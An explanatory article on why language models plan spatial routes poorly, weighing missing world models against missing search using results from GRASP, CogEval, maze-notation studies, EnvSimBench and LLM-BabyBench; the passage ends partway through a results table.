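# Why language models plan badly in space: missing world models or missing search

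## The failures and what they could mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A map can be written as text, with letters for objects and lines for rows, so a language model can read one and write out a route across it. For several years those routes were often poor. Models took steps that achieved nothing, passed by nearby objects they were supposed to collect, and failed to return to their starting point.

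Researchers disagree about why the models failed. One explanation is that they lacked a world model, an accurate internal picture of the space and of what each move does in it. Another is that they had a world model but never searched, meaning they didn't compare possible routes before choosing one. A third is that memory limits and test conditions caused the failures, and a fourth is that the models relied on shortcuts learned in training, which involve neither a world model nor search. The distinction matters in practice because improving a model's world model or its search does little if the fault lies in the other.

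### The GRASP benchmark

*GRASP* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, on which all three failures appeared. Each problem is an 11-by-11 grid drawn in keyboard characters: A for the agent, E for a unit of energy, O for an obstacle, and dashes and vertical bars between the cells. The agent has 20 steps and uses one each time it moves one cell, picks up energy (TAKE) or puts down everything it carries (DROP). Only energy it drops in its starting cell counts towards the score. An invalid action, such as walking off the edge, changes nothing in the grid.

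Across the 16,000 problems, the energy may lie at random, mostly in one half of the grid, in clusters or along a spiral, with or without obstacles. The agent may start near the centre or near the edge, and it may move in four directions or eight. It may have a carrying limit of two units or no carrying limit, and each action may use 0.3 units of energy or none.

In *GRASP* (2024), Tang and Kejriwal tested three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-mini. They added o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, in a revision; the abstract of the first version, from July 2024, lists only the other two. Each model received the rules and the whole grid at once and had to return its complete list of actions without seeing the result of any move. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o each attempted 1,600 problems, a tenth of the benchmark, and o1-mini attempted 800.

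GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst. It often passed through cells with energy without collecting it, repeatedly ran into an obstacle, and did not return to the starting cell. GPT-4o collected energy and mostly avoided obstacles, but it missed energy close by and took unnecessary steps. o1-mini had milder versions of both faults. It generally went to nearby cells first but sometimes missed one or took a longer route than necessary. These descriptions come from example routes. Tang and Kejriwal also show six bad routes by GPT-4o, including one that runs off the grid and one that goes back and forth between the same cells, but they selected these as failures and do not count how often each kind occurred.

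The scores cover every problem the agents attempted. Tang and Kejriwal compared the models with two simple programs, one that takes a random walk and a "greedy" one that heads for the nearest energy.

| Agent | Average energy, no step cost | Average energy, 0.3 per step | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | 3.14 | −2.44 | 0.35 |
| o1-mini | 2.39 | −3.02 | −0.31 |
| Random walk | 1.68 | −3.97 | −1.14 |
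| GPT-4o | 1.34 | −3.76 | −1.21 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.25 | −5.30 | −2.02 |

The column without a step cost is the better measure of route quality. When every action uses 0.3 units of energy, most short trips lose energy. For example, fetching one unit from a neighbouring cell takes four actions, which use 1.2 units. An agent that returned an empty list would score zero and beat every average in the column with a step cost, including the greedy baseline's. The negative scores in that column therefore reflect both poor routes and a failure to work out that staying put was often better.

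All three models are now several generations old. GPT-5.4 scores 99% on *SnorkelSpatial*, the company Snorkel AI's own set of spatial questions about a two-dimensional grid. Answering questions about a grid is easier than planning a route through one, and later sections show what has changed in planning. The old failures are still worth examining because most of the argument about maps and search began with models of this kind.

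Tang and Kejriwal took GPT-4o's routes as a sign that it could recognise spatial relations but made limited use of them in planning. They may be right, but a bad route could result from more than one fault.

### States, world models and search

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In GRASP it consists of the agent's cell, the energy it carries, the cells that still hold energy or obstacles, the energy already in the starting cell and the number of steps left. A *transition rule* gives the next state from the present state and an action. RIGHT raises the agent's column number by one unless an obstacle or the edge is in the way. TAKE empties the agent's cell if it holds energy and otherwise does nothing. In *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Tang and Kejriwal (2025) write the rule as a function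 T. They define a valid plan as a list of actions that leads from the initial state to one of the goal states when T is applied for each action in turn.

GRASP has no single goal, since more energy is always better, so a value has to take the goal's place. Let s₀ be the starting state, π a plan of at most N actions, and T(s₀, π) the state in which that plan ends. Let V be the value of the outcome: the energy in the starting cell, less whatever the steps cost. Planning then means finding

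π* = argmax V(T(s₀, π)), over every plan π of at most N actions,

where "argmax" stands for the plan that makes the value highest. With four directions, TAKE and DROP, there are 6²⁰ lists of 20 actions, about 3.7 quadrillion. Nobody tries them all. What a real agent works out is at best

π̂ = argmax V̂(T̂(ŝ₀, π)), over the plans π in a set C,

where the hats mark the agent's own versions of each quantity and C contains only the plans it actually considers.

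An error in any of these terms can make the plan fail. If ŝ₀ is wrong, the agent has misread the grid and plans for a different one. If T̂ is wrong, the agent mispredicts the effect of some action, or it applies the rule correctly a few times and then loses track of the current state. *State tracking* means keeping a correct record of position, objects held and cells changed over many actions, and a model can fail at it while giving the right answer about any single move. If V̂ is wrong, the agent may count energy it has picked up as energy scored, which would be enough to cause GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure to go home. If C is too small, the agent never considers the best plan.

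An agent can also calculate the right choice and then do something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes this "knowing-doing gap" in the language model Gemma2 27B. The model had to choose repeatedly among options using a standard formula that balances known payoffs against untried possibilities. The researchers compared the values it calculated with the correct ones, and separately checked whether it picked the option with the highest value.

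From here on, *world model* means ŝ₀ and T̂ together, an internal representation of a layout and of how actions change it that is good enough to predict where a series of moves leads. It need not be complete. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, a world model must represent whatever is sufficient for useful prediction and control. For GRASP, that means where the energy and obstacles are and what the actions do.

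Other definitions are weaker or have different requirements, and some of the disagreement over language models is about what "world model" means. Sutton and Barto, whose textbook is the standard introduction to reinforcement learning (training by reward), count as a model anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Even a long table of memorised answers would qualify. It would not qualify under the definition in *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), which requires that a simple function can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity. But that definition covers only the present state, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet it and still be unable to predict where three moves to the right would take it.

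They add a condition that matters for text grids. If an equally simple function could read the state straight from the input, the network has not *learned* the world model, because the data already contained it. GRASP's prompt does contain the whole map, laid out visually, but a language model receives it as one long string, in which the cell directly below another comes two lines later, after a row of dashes. The model itself has to turn that string into a form it can use to work out what is below its position.

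*Search* means generating and comparing several possible action sequences before choosing one. In the formula, C must hold more than one plan and the agent must evaluate them. *Greedy choice* means taking the action that looks best now, without looking further ahead. (*LLMs are Greedy Agents* uses the word slightly differently, to mean picking the best option among those already tried.) Many procedures look further ahead than greedy choice without trying everything. One is *breadth-first search*, which explores all positions one step away, then all positions two steps away, and so on, and so finds a shortest path.

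Search depends on a world model, because an agent cannot usefully compare plans without some way of predicting their outcomes. Having an excellent world model does not guarantee that the agent will use it to compare plans. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) based their diagnosis on this dependence in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, arguing that language models cannot explore alternative courses of action as people do because they lack an internal world model. If language models do have one, their failure to search would need another explanation.

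### One route from two different faults

A single row of cells is enough to show the difficulty.

| Cell | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | energy | start | empty | energy | energy |

The agent starts at 0 and may use 12 actions, with no cost per step. One plan collects the two units on the right in nine actions: RIGHT, RIGHT, TAKE, RIGHT, TAKE, LEFT, LEFT, LEFT, DROP. A longer plan fetches the unit on the left first: LEFT, TAKE, RIGHT, RIGHT, RIGHT, TAKE, RIGHT, TAKE, LEFT, LEFT, LEFT, DROP. It uses all 12 actions and brings back all three units, so no plan can do better.

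A model that misreads cell −1 as empty but makes no other mistakes could examine all 16.8 million lists of 12 actions, and every shorter list, without finding one that it predicts will return more than two units. The quickest way to get two units takes nine actions, so the model outputs that route.

Another model could read every cell and apply every rule correctly but never compare plans. If it goes right because there is more energy there, returns home within the budget and stops, it also produces the nine-action route. A model without search that always went to the nearest energy would instead start by going left. Because the two nine-action answers are identical, neither the route nor its score shows which fault produced it.

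Asking about the *other* plan distinguishes the two models. If we show each model the 12-action plan and ask how much energy will be in the starting cell at the end, the misreading model works through the plan, finds nothing to take at −1, and answers two. The model that never compares plans answers three. If asked which plan is better, it picks the longer one, which it could have recognised as better but never considered.

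The wording of the question matters because both models correctly answer "cell 0" if the experimenter asks only where the agent ends up. Adding up lefts and rights takes no knowledge of where the energy is. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its own prediction test, where a model can compute the final position without consulting the layout if the moves meet no blocked cell or closed door.

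We would expect the answer "two" from a model that misread the map, but a model with a perfect map could also give it by losing count somewhere in the 12 actions. Asking a simpler question, about what cell −1 contains, would separate these cases. The answer "three" shows that the model can predict the outcome of a plan it is given. Finding out whether it makes such predictions while writing its own route would take evidence from inside the model.

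### The same test in other fields

Researchers in machine translation met this problem some years earlier. A typical translation program has a model that scores possible translations and a search procedure that looks for one with a high score. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search guaranteed to find the translation the model scored highest, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences with German as the target. The ordinary procedure, which keeps the ten most promising partial translations at each step, had missed the top-scoring translation for 57.7% of the sentences. When the exact search replaced it, however, translation quality fell from 30.3 to 2.1 on the standard BLEU scale, because the model gave its highest score to an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences. The ordinary procedure's search errors had hidden this fault in the model.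 Similarly, giving a language model more opportunity to compare routes may make its routes worse if it compares them on a faulty map.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), a study of robot control, comes closer still to the one-row test. It examined planners that work from camera images in simulation. A learned world model predicts the outcome of a series of actions, and a separate optimiser tries thousands of series to find the one whose predicted outcome looks most like a picture of the goal. When a planner failed, Jia and colleagues had its world model score a solution known to work. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the model scored the known solution above all 900 recorded candidates in 17 of 20 failures, so the optimiser had failed to find a plan that the model would have ranked first. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution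 never scored better than the optimiser's own candidates.

They could trace the Metaworld failures further, to the planner's predictions of outcomes (T̂ in the formula) rather than its measure of closeness to the goal (V̂). That measure separated successes from failures very well when they applied it to real outcomes (0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) but hardly at all when they applied it to predicted ones (0.54). A search four times larger brought the real outcome closer to the goal only where the failures had come from search. With language models too, scoring a bad plan above the known solution shows that the scoring is at fault, but the search may have missed good plans as well.

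A success rate alone doesn't provide this information. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) divide the failure rate of such a system into failures that no planner could avoid with the same model and amount of computing, and failures that a better planner would have avoided. They kept the world models fixed, substituted a planner that searched more sensibly, and saw failures drop from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore due to the search, even though people had been using these success rates to rank the models.

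That substitution is simple when the world model and the planner are separate programs. In a language model, both would be in the same network, if they exist at all, so there is no separate optimiser to remove. Experimenters instead have to ask the model for predictions, look inside the network, or supply the suspected missing part from outside and see whether the routes improve.

### What the greedy baseline can support

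GRASP contains none of these tests. It has routes and scores, and GPT-4o's score of 1.34 does not show how much of the failure came from misreading and how much from missing search. The one comparison in the benchmark that helps somewhat to distinguish these causes is between the language models and the greedy agent. Tang and Kejriwal describe that agent as having perfect knowledge of the grid and no planning abilities, and it beat every language model they tested. One could argue that a lack of planning cannot be what held GPT-4o down to 1.34, because an agent that does not plan scored 3.14.

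How much we can conclude from this depends on what the greedy agent does, and the paper's Methods section shows that it does more than the description suggests. From its current cell, the agent runs a breadth-first search to find the nearest energy. Before setting out, it checks that enough steps remain to get there, come back and drop the load. If so, it takes the energy and repeats the procedure. If not, it retraces all its moves to the starting cell and executes DROP. So the program looks ahead a little, counts its steps exactly and always brings its energy back to the starting cell.

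The random walk has the same scripted ending. It makes six random moves with a TAKE after each, retraces them and drops what it has, for 19 actions in all. The language models had to work out the return themselves, which helps explain why an agent that can't see the grid outscored GPT-4o by 1.68 to 1.34 when steps carried no penalty. (Over all settings, the difference was not statistically significant.) Because GRASP records only the energy that reached the starting cell, its scores don't show how much of the models' shortfall was energy they collected but left elsewhere.

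Even so, the greedy agent is a mediocre planner. It never compares two complete routes, which is what the models failed to do according to the search explanation. On the one-row grid it would go left, take the unit at −1, cross to +2 and take the unit there. Its rule of retracing every step would then put +3 out of reach, so it would walk back by way of −1 and finish with two units after 11 actions. On a full grid, a trip out and back along one path can return at most six units in 20 actions, while a loop through the right cells can return nine. The agent also did worse with eight directions than with four (−0.10 against 0.80, averaged over the other settings), though extra directions cannot make the best available route worse.

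Its short searches are also undemanding. In the grids with randomly placed energy, about half the cells are full, so an agent away from the edge has a 15 in 16 chance of starting next to at least one cell with energy. A language model that read the grid correctly, stepped to the nearest energy, kept count and retraced its path would have scored about as well as the greedy agent. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-mini all scored lower, so some simpler ability was failing too, and a lack of deep search (comparing whole routes several goals ahead) cannot fully explain their results.

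The comparison does not show which part the language models got wrong. They may have misread the grid, lost track of their position and steps, failed to save enough steps for the return, or failed to find the nearest energy, which itself takes a little search. The two sides' inputs also differed. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark that separates failures to work out the state of things from failures to act on it, requires a reference agent to lack exactly the information that the tested agent lacks. GRASP's greedy agent gets the same grid as the language models, but in a form a program can use directly, while the models must reconstruct rows and columns from a string of characters. Its lead therefore includes whatever the models lost by having to read the grid, and this supports the world-model explanation only if reading is where they went wrong.

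The argument is weaker for o1-mini than the headline scores suggest. Nearly all of the greedy agent's lead over o1-mini came from problems without a carrying limit, where the greedy agent averaged 1.50 and o1-mini 0.24. When agents could carry only two units at a time, the greedy agent, which ignores the limit, averaged −0.81 and o1-mini −0.87.

The next generation of models overtook the greedy agent. On 100 GRASP problems in 2025, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that o3-mini averaged −1.03 when it reasoned in words before giving its plan and 0.16 when it wrote a program to do the planning, while the greedy agent averaged −3.61. Averages can fall below zero only when steps use energy. That condition favors an agent that can stop early over one that always uses most of its 20 steps, so part of o3-mini's advantage may have come from shorter trips.

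## The view that models lack a usable world model

Language models have planned maze routes that are longer than necessary and routes that go through walls. A planner that knows the maze but never compares routes may choose a long one, but it has no reason to go through a wall. Routes through walls are therefore the best reason to think that some models plan without an accurate world model.

Researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a network trained on taxi routes and found it incoherent. Models playing unfamiliar grid games have formed false theories of the rules. But most of the evidence that models lack a usable world model comes from behavioural tests, which check whether a model can do the things that a map makes possible. Psychologists devised similar tests for rats long before language models existed.

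### Changing the maze

Edward Tolman's experiments showed that rats that had explored a maze without a reward could quickly find the shortest route to one added later. This challenged the dominant theory of the time, that animals learn only through reward, and suggested that the rats had stored how the places in the maze connect. Psychologists call this representation a *cognitive map*. An animal with such a map can take a shortcut when a new path opens or a detour when an old one closes, which it could not do with only a memorised route.

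In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues turned experiments of this type into written prompts in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. The simplest prompt describes six rooms. From the lobby, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds $50. Choosing room 2 earns the most money, and a model can get this right just by tracking which of the first two rooms came before the larger sum.

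Follow-up prompts then change one part of the world. In the reward version, the model is placed in room 3, goes on to room 5 and finds $100 there. In the connection version, room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5. Either change makes room 1 the right choice from the lobby. Neither prompt mentions room 1, so a model that has stored only "room 2 pays best" will repeat its old answer. To answer correctly, it has to combine the new information with the earlier fact that room 1 leads to room 3.

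Momennejad and colleagues ran such tests on eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude. They used six graphs (networks of places and connections), ranging from simple lines to dense clusters with few links between them. Some prompts replaced the rooms with people or objects. They collected 30 answers per prompt from OpenAI's models at each of three randomness settings, but only one from each of the other models, so the results for GPT-4 are the most reliable.

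GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It averaged 0.67 after the reward changed and 0.60 after a connection changed. Those averages cover several graphs, but a coin toss would score 0.5 in the six-room world, so they are weak evidence of a map.

Models did worst on the clustered graphs. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at the lowest randomness setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others. Models invented connections, took unnecessarily long paths and went in loops. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans used a connection that did not exist. The models did worse on a tree of seven places than on a graph of 12 arranged in parallel lines, so the number of places did not explain the difficulty. Momennejad and colleagues point out that the prompts for simple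 graphs include whole routes, which a model can copy and adjust. The prompts for clustered graphs give only single connections, so the model has to assemble the route.

They named two possible causes, which could operate together. The models may not represent how the places connect, or they may fail to "unroll" a route, meaning to chain single connections together until they reach the goal. The models did well when asked only to list which rooms connect, which seems to favour the second explanation.

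That result does not rule out a faulty map, however, because a map can be accurate enough to pass a quiz and still be unusable for planning. Suppose a model gets each connection wrong about 5.5% of the time and its errors are independent. Its list of connections would look nearly perfect, but a fifth of its four-step plans would contain an invented connection. At 20 steps, the limit in GRASP, only a third of its plans would contain none.

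But occasional slips cannot explain 30 failures out of 30 on a short path. To leave a cluster, a model has to find one of the few places that link to the next cluster, which requires some looking ahead even with a perfect list. The three kinds of failure probably have different causes. An invented connection is an error in the world model at the moment of planning, while an overlong path through real connections could come from a lack of search alone. A loop could come from either problem, or from losing track of the places already visited.

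Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, came closer to the original animal experiments. They showed models a walkthrough of an environment that reached the goal by detours, then asked them to reach it by a shortcut that was not in the walkthrough. In the text version, the walkthrough was a series of small maps made of text characters, each centred on the current position. On a scale where 100 means always arriving by the shortest path, GPT-4o scored 26.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20.0. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report checking that the models could understand the inputs, and conclude that the models lacked spatial cognition.

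A companion task makes this result harder to interpret. In that task, the walkthrough took the shortest route and the model only had to repeat it, which requires memory but no map. GPT-4o scored 27.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.5. If a missing map had been the only problem, both models should have retraced routes much better than they found shortcuts. They must also have been failing at something more basic, such as remembering the walkthrough or acting on it step by step.

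### One maze in two notations

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a more recent argument for this view. They gave four models the same mazes in two text formats. One format lists every pair of connected cells by their coordinates, such as (0,0) and (0,1). The other draws the maze row by row, with # for each wall and a dot for each open space. The mazes ranged from 5×5 to 9×9 cells, with 50 of each size, and the start and goal were in opposite corners.

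The table gives the percentage of routes that matched the reference solution when the model was prompted to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |
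| GPT-5-mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Li and colleagues summarise Gemini-2.5-Flash's results on mazes up to 7×7 as 80–86% on lists and 16–34% on grids, although its list score at 6×6 was 78%. With five worked examples in the prompt, Gemini still scored 80% on 5×5 lists and 34% on grids. GPT-5-mini is the exception, with low scores in both formats.

Li and colleagues infer that the models have no robust spatial world model, only methods tied to a particular notation. If a model turns a maze into an internal map and plans on that map, the notation should matter only while the model is reading, and it should then plan equally well from any notation. A large difference in performance between notations would therefore mean that the model has no common map behind them.

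This inference assumes that the model reads both notations equally well. A change of notation can lower scores even in people, who do have cognitive maps. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' study, people who had seen a walkthrough as small map images picked out the correct sketch of the environment every time, but those who had seen it as text characters did so only 67% of the time.

There is also direct evidence that models misread drawings. In *Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis in robotics, van Noesel (2026) gave two Gemini models the same mazes in 11 notations. On the medium and large mazes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong coordinates for the starting cell in 78% of cases when the maze was an image and in 55% when it was drawn in text characters. Even a thorough search is useless if it starts in the wrong cell. Both models did best with a structured list of each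 cell's neighbours, even though it produced the longest prompts.

The notation also seems to influence how a model searches. When van Noesel checked Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning for terms from formal search procedures, such as "queue" and "visited", they appeared more often when the maze was given as a list of connections. With images and character drawings, they appeared in fewer than 20% of cases, and the model relied more on rules of thumb such as heading down and to the right. Li and colleagues' comparison may therefore have changed the search as well as the map. Two other notations, which describe the maze cell by cell, help to separate these effects. Gemini mostly used rules of thumb on them too, but it got much further through the maze than with drawings. Since the search method was similar, most of that difference probably came from how well it read the maze.

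A model that misreads a maze has a faulty world model of that maze, so the point about reading narrows the claim that models lack a usable world model but does not refute it. Gemini-2.5-Flash could build a usable map of a small maze from a list, but often could not from a drawing. Anyone trying to improve its routes therefore has reason to change the notation before adding more search.

### What the maze scores measure

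Which format works better also depends on whether the model reasons in writing. When Li and colleagues asked for only the route through 5×5 mazes, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 8% from lists and 34% from grids. Step-by-step reasoning raised its list score to 86% but left its grid score at 34%. Claude-Haiku-4.5's list score rose from 0% to 78%. Lists are easy to use in written reasoning because the model can find a cell's neighbours by looking up its coordinates, whereas it has to work them out from a drawing like those in GRASP.

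The CogEval results were similar. On one of the shortcut tasks, prompting GPT-4 to reason in writing raised its average from 0.56 to 1.00, but the prompt did not help when the shortcut was a teleporter (0.54 without it and 0.50 with it). A poor answer produced without extended written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot build a map, though it may still show that the model does not have one ready when it starts to answer. According to Li and colleagues, the most common failure without reasoning was to head straight for the goal and ignore the walls.

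The scoring may also make the models look worse than they were. Li and colleagues counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched one reference solution, but their mazes contain loops and can have more than one valid route. Gemini still matched the reference 86% of the time on small mazes, but under exact matching a valid alternative route counts as wrong, just as a route through a wall does.

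GPT-5-mini's results are especially hard to explain by the lack of a world model. It matched the reference route on only 30% of the 5×5 mazes given as lists. But when Li and colleagues used the same format and maze size to ask it 200 true-or-false questions about which of two cells was nearer by the shortest path, it got every one right. It could not have done that by guessing, and its explanations gave the shortest paths, so it was able to work out distances in mazes of that size.

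Li and colleagues also trained small T5 language models on mazes, and the results support the view somewhat better. A model trained on 5×5 mazes solved 81% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9% of 9×9 mazes. The rule for moving between connected cells is the same at any size, so a model that had learned it should have done better on the larger mazes. Longer routes offer more chances for error, but they cannot account for the whole drop, because a model trained on 9×9 mazes solved 54% of them.

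### Asking for the same distance twice

If a model keeps one map throughout a conversation, its answers about that map should agree. Li and colleagues tested this with sets of four true-or-false questions about distances in a maze. Each prompt contained a full set, and the fourth question repeated the first. They used lists of connections, which had given the better route scores, and compared the model's explanations for its first and fourth answers.

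Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini usually recalculated the answer when a question was repeated. Gemini wrote out the same breadth-first search twice. Li and colleagues infer from this that models treat each question separately instead of building up knowledge of the maze. But these were the accurate models, scoring between 94% and 100% on both the first and the repeated question at 5×5. Claude-Haiku-4.5 referred back to its "previous analysis", and its scores on the two questions were equal at every maze size, but they ranged from 32% to 60%, about what guessing would produce. A model can reuse a guess without having a good map, and it can recalculate a distance even if its map is excellent.

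On 5×5 mazes, DeepSeek-Chat scored 50% the first time and 84% when asked the identical question again, so it must have changed its answer on at least 17 of the 50 mazes. It would not have done so if it had been using one fixed map of each maze.

The answer format suggests another explanation for the jump to 84% when the question was repeated. DeepSeek-Chat was told to answer "True" or "False" first and explain afterwards. If it kept to that order, it had written no working before its first answer, but could use its earlier working when it answered again. Its scores on the two new questions in between stayed near chance, at 52% and 56%, as we would expect if it did well only where it had already written out the relevant paths. In that case, the jump came from reusing an earlier computation, which is the ability the test was meant to show it lacked.

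In another test, Li and colleagues asked the models three questions about the corners and centre of a maze and told them they could reuse earlier results. The researchers checked whether the models scored higher on the third question than on the first two. Gemini and Claude gained 2.6 and 1.6 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek lost 2.2 and 2.4.

Small differences are unsurprising here because the first two questions don't supply the distances needed for the third. The first question compares the distances from the top-left corner to the centre and to the top-right corner. The second compares the distances from the bottom-right corner to the centre and to the bottom-left corner. The third compares the distances from the top-right corner to the centre and to the bottom-left corner. A model could sometimes combine parts of the earlier routes, but one with a perfect map could just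 as well work out the third answer from scratch.

GPT-5-mini's results in this test are doubtful for a different reason. It scored 4% on the 9×9 mazes, where guessing would give about 50%, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence is behavioural, and that a model might encode a maze's structure without using it consistently.

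### Rare failures in a strong model

The view becomes harder to defend when a model nearly always succeeds. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) argue that even such a model's failures can reveal that it lacks an understanding of space. They gave models maps drawn in text characters and asked for a route to the goal, both drawn on the map and written as coordinates. An answer counted as a success only if it reproduced the map exactly and gave the same route in both forms, and if that route avoided obstacles and moved only up, down, left or right.

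GPT-5 succeeded in all 100 attempts on each of four maps, three of them complete and one with some unknown cells. It scored 93% on another map, where every route to the goal crosses an unknown cell. For that map, Han and colleagues accepted either a route that assumes an unknown cell is passable or a statement that no route exists if unknown cells are impassable. They describe the failures as forbidden diagonal moves, but give the number as both "two" and 7%. In their abstract, they cite a "lack of structural spatial understanding" as an example of what such failures expose.

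However, a model could place every cell correctly and still move diagonally because it briefly failed to apply the rule about directions. That would still be an error about which actions are allowed, but GPT-5 had followed the same rule in all 400 attempts on the other maps, so this looks more like an occasional lapse than a missing world model. An occasional lapse can still matter a great deal for a robot, which was Han and colleagues' main concern.

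The older models' results fit this view better. GPT-4o succeeded 80% of the time on the easiest map and never on the others, where its routes often stopped partway. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, failed every time and could not even copy the map without errors.

Gemini-2.5-Flash matched the reference route on at most 34% of Li and colleagues' drawn mazes, but it succeeded on 66%, 93% and 73% of attempts at Han and colleagues' three complete maps, where any valid route counted. The maps and prompts differed, and 100 attempts at one map are weak evidence about other maps. Still, the results suggest that Gemini's trouble with drawn grids depended on the particular drawings and the scoring. Han and colleagues did not score route length, so their results do not show whether any of these models searched for a short route.

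### Predicting what an action changes

The tests so far have judged the map mainly by the routes or distances a model produces. A more direct method is to give the model the full current state and an action, and ask for the next state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) did this with software tools. Each of its 400 problems contains a program's stored records, a command and the code that executes it. The model has to predict the program's reply and every change to the records, so it needs neither search nor memory of earlier steps.

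Seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the test without extended reasoning. They correctly predicted the resulting records 99–100% of the time when the command changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. The near-perfect scores mean little by themselves, since a model that always predicted "no change" would get 100% on those problems. Accuracy fell from 36–72% when the command made one change to 0–4% when it made five.

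Even with written reasoning switched on, the models correctly predicted only 19–25% of the cases in which the state changed. Many of their replies were right even when the records were wrong, so someone who saw only the replies would have missed the errors.

Some of these failures were unavoidable because certain commands store the exact time at which they run, which no model can predict from the code. In one example with five changes, Qwen3.5 identified every record that would change and failed only because its guess at the time was off by about 34 seconds. Such values appeared in only 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes.

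Other failures were plain errors about the state or the rule. In one problem, a command added three wildlife sightings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for having invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that a task was already complete when the records in its prompt said it was in progress. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's general knowledge of how such programs work overrode the information in its prompt. This is good evidence that a model can have the state and the rule in its prompt and still predict the wrong outcome.

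It is less clear how far the result applies to grids. Software commands can change several unrelated records at once, while a move on a grid usually changes one or two things in a regular way. Regularity helped in EnvSimBench, where nearly all the models correctly predicted the effects of a command that made ten changes, because the changes blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar. In LLM-BabyBench, models accurately predicted the results of moves on small grids.

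The most impressive spatial result is GPT-5.4's 99% on SnorkelSpatial. Each of the benchmark's 330 problems describes a board with several particles, then lists 10 to 200 actions that move or rotate the board and the particles. The particles turn with the board, and a particle that crosses one edge reappears at the opposite one. The model then has to say where a particle is or which way it faces. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 74%, while gpt-5-chat, a version that answers without extended reasoning, scored 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 15% despite reasoning at length, so extended reasoning alone was not enough for a high score.

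GPT-5.4's score rules out a general inability to apply spatial rules over many steps. The task does not test whether the model can turn a drawing into a map, because the prompt gives the positions as coordinates and the board has no walls. In EnvSimBench, GPT-5.4 predicted only 23% of the state changes, with or without extended reasoning, so its ability to predict the effects of actions depends heavily on the kind of rules it must apply.

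## The view that models have a world model but do not search

In *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), even older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, correctly predicted the result of an action in a text gridworld 96–100% of the time. Yet GPT-4 invented connections when it had to plan routes in CogEval. Perhaps such a model represents the space well enough but considers too few routes through it.

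The most detailed evidence for this view comes from LLM-BabyBench, which tests prediction and planning in the same simulated world. The revised version available in October 2026 also describes how two Claude models build their routes.

### Predicting and planning in one world

LLM-BabyBench, by Malek and colleagues, adapts BabyAI, a set of small worlds in which an agent walks through rooms, opens doors and carries objects. In BabyAI, the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In LLM-BabyBench, the prompt gives the grid size, the agent's position and direction, and every object's type, colour and coordinates. It also explains the six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, and toggle, which opens or closes a door. Only moving forward changes the agent's position, and it cannot enter an occupied cell. A model therefore does not need to explore, guess the rules or decipher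 a drawing.

In the Predict task, the model receives a starting state and a list of actions and must give the agent's final position and direction. In Plan, it writes a list of actions to bring the agent next to a red ball. In Decompose, it breaks a longer mission into subgoals, such as going to an object or opening a door.

OmniBot, a hand-written program with access to the whole grid, solves every problem in the benchmark. Its routes are close to the shortest possible, though a model occasionally finds a shorter one. Malek and colleagues run each model's plan in the simulated world to check whether it works, and use the length of OmniBot's plan as the measure of how long a solution each problem needs.

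They tested seven models on 320 problems per task, with three attempts at each problem. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last column gives the *planning horizon*, the solution length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%.

| Model | Predict, all | Predict, 26+ actions | Plan, all | Plan, 31+ actions | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 98 | 93 | 75 | 36 | about 30 |
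| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 | 77 | 77 | 22 | about 25 |
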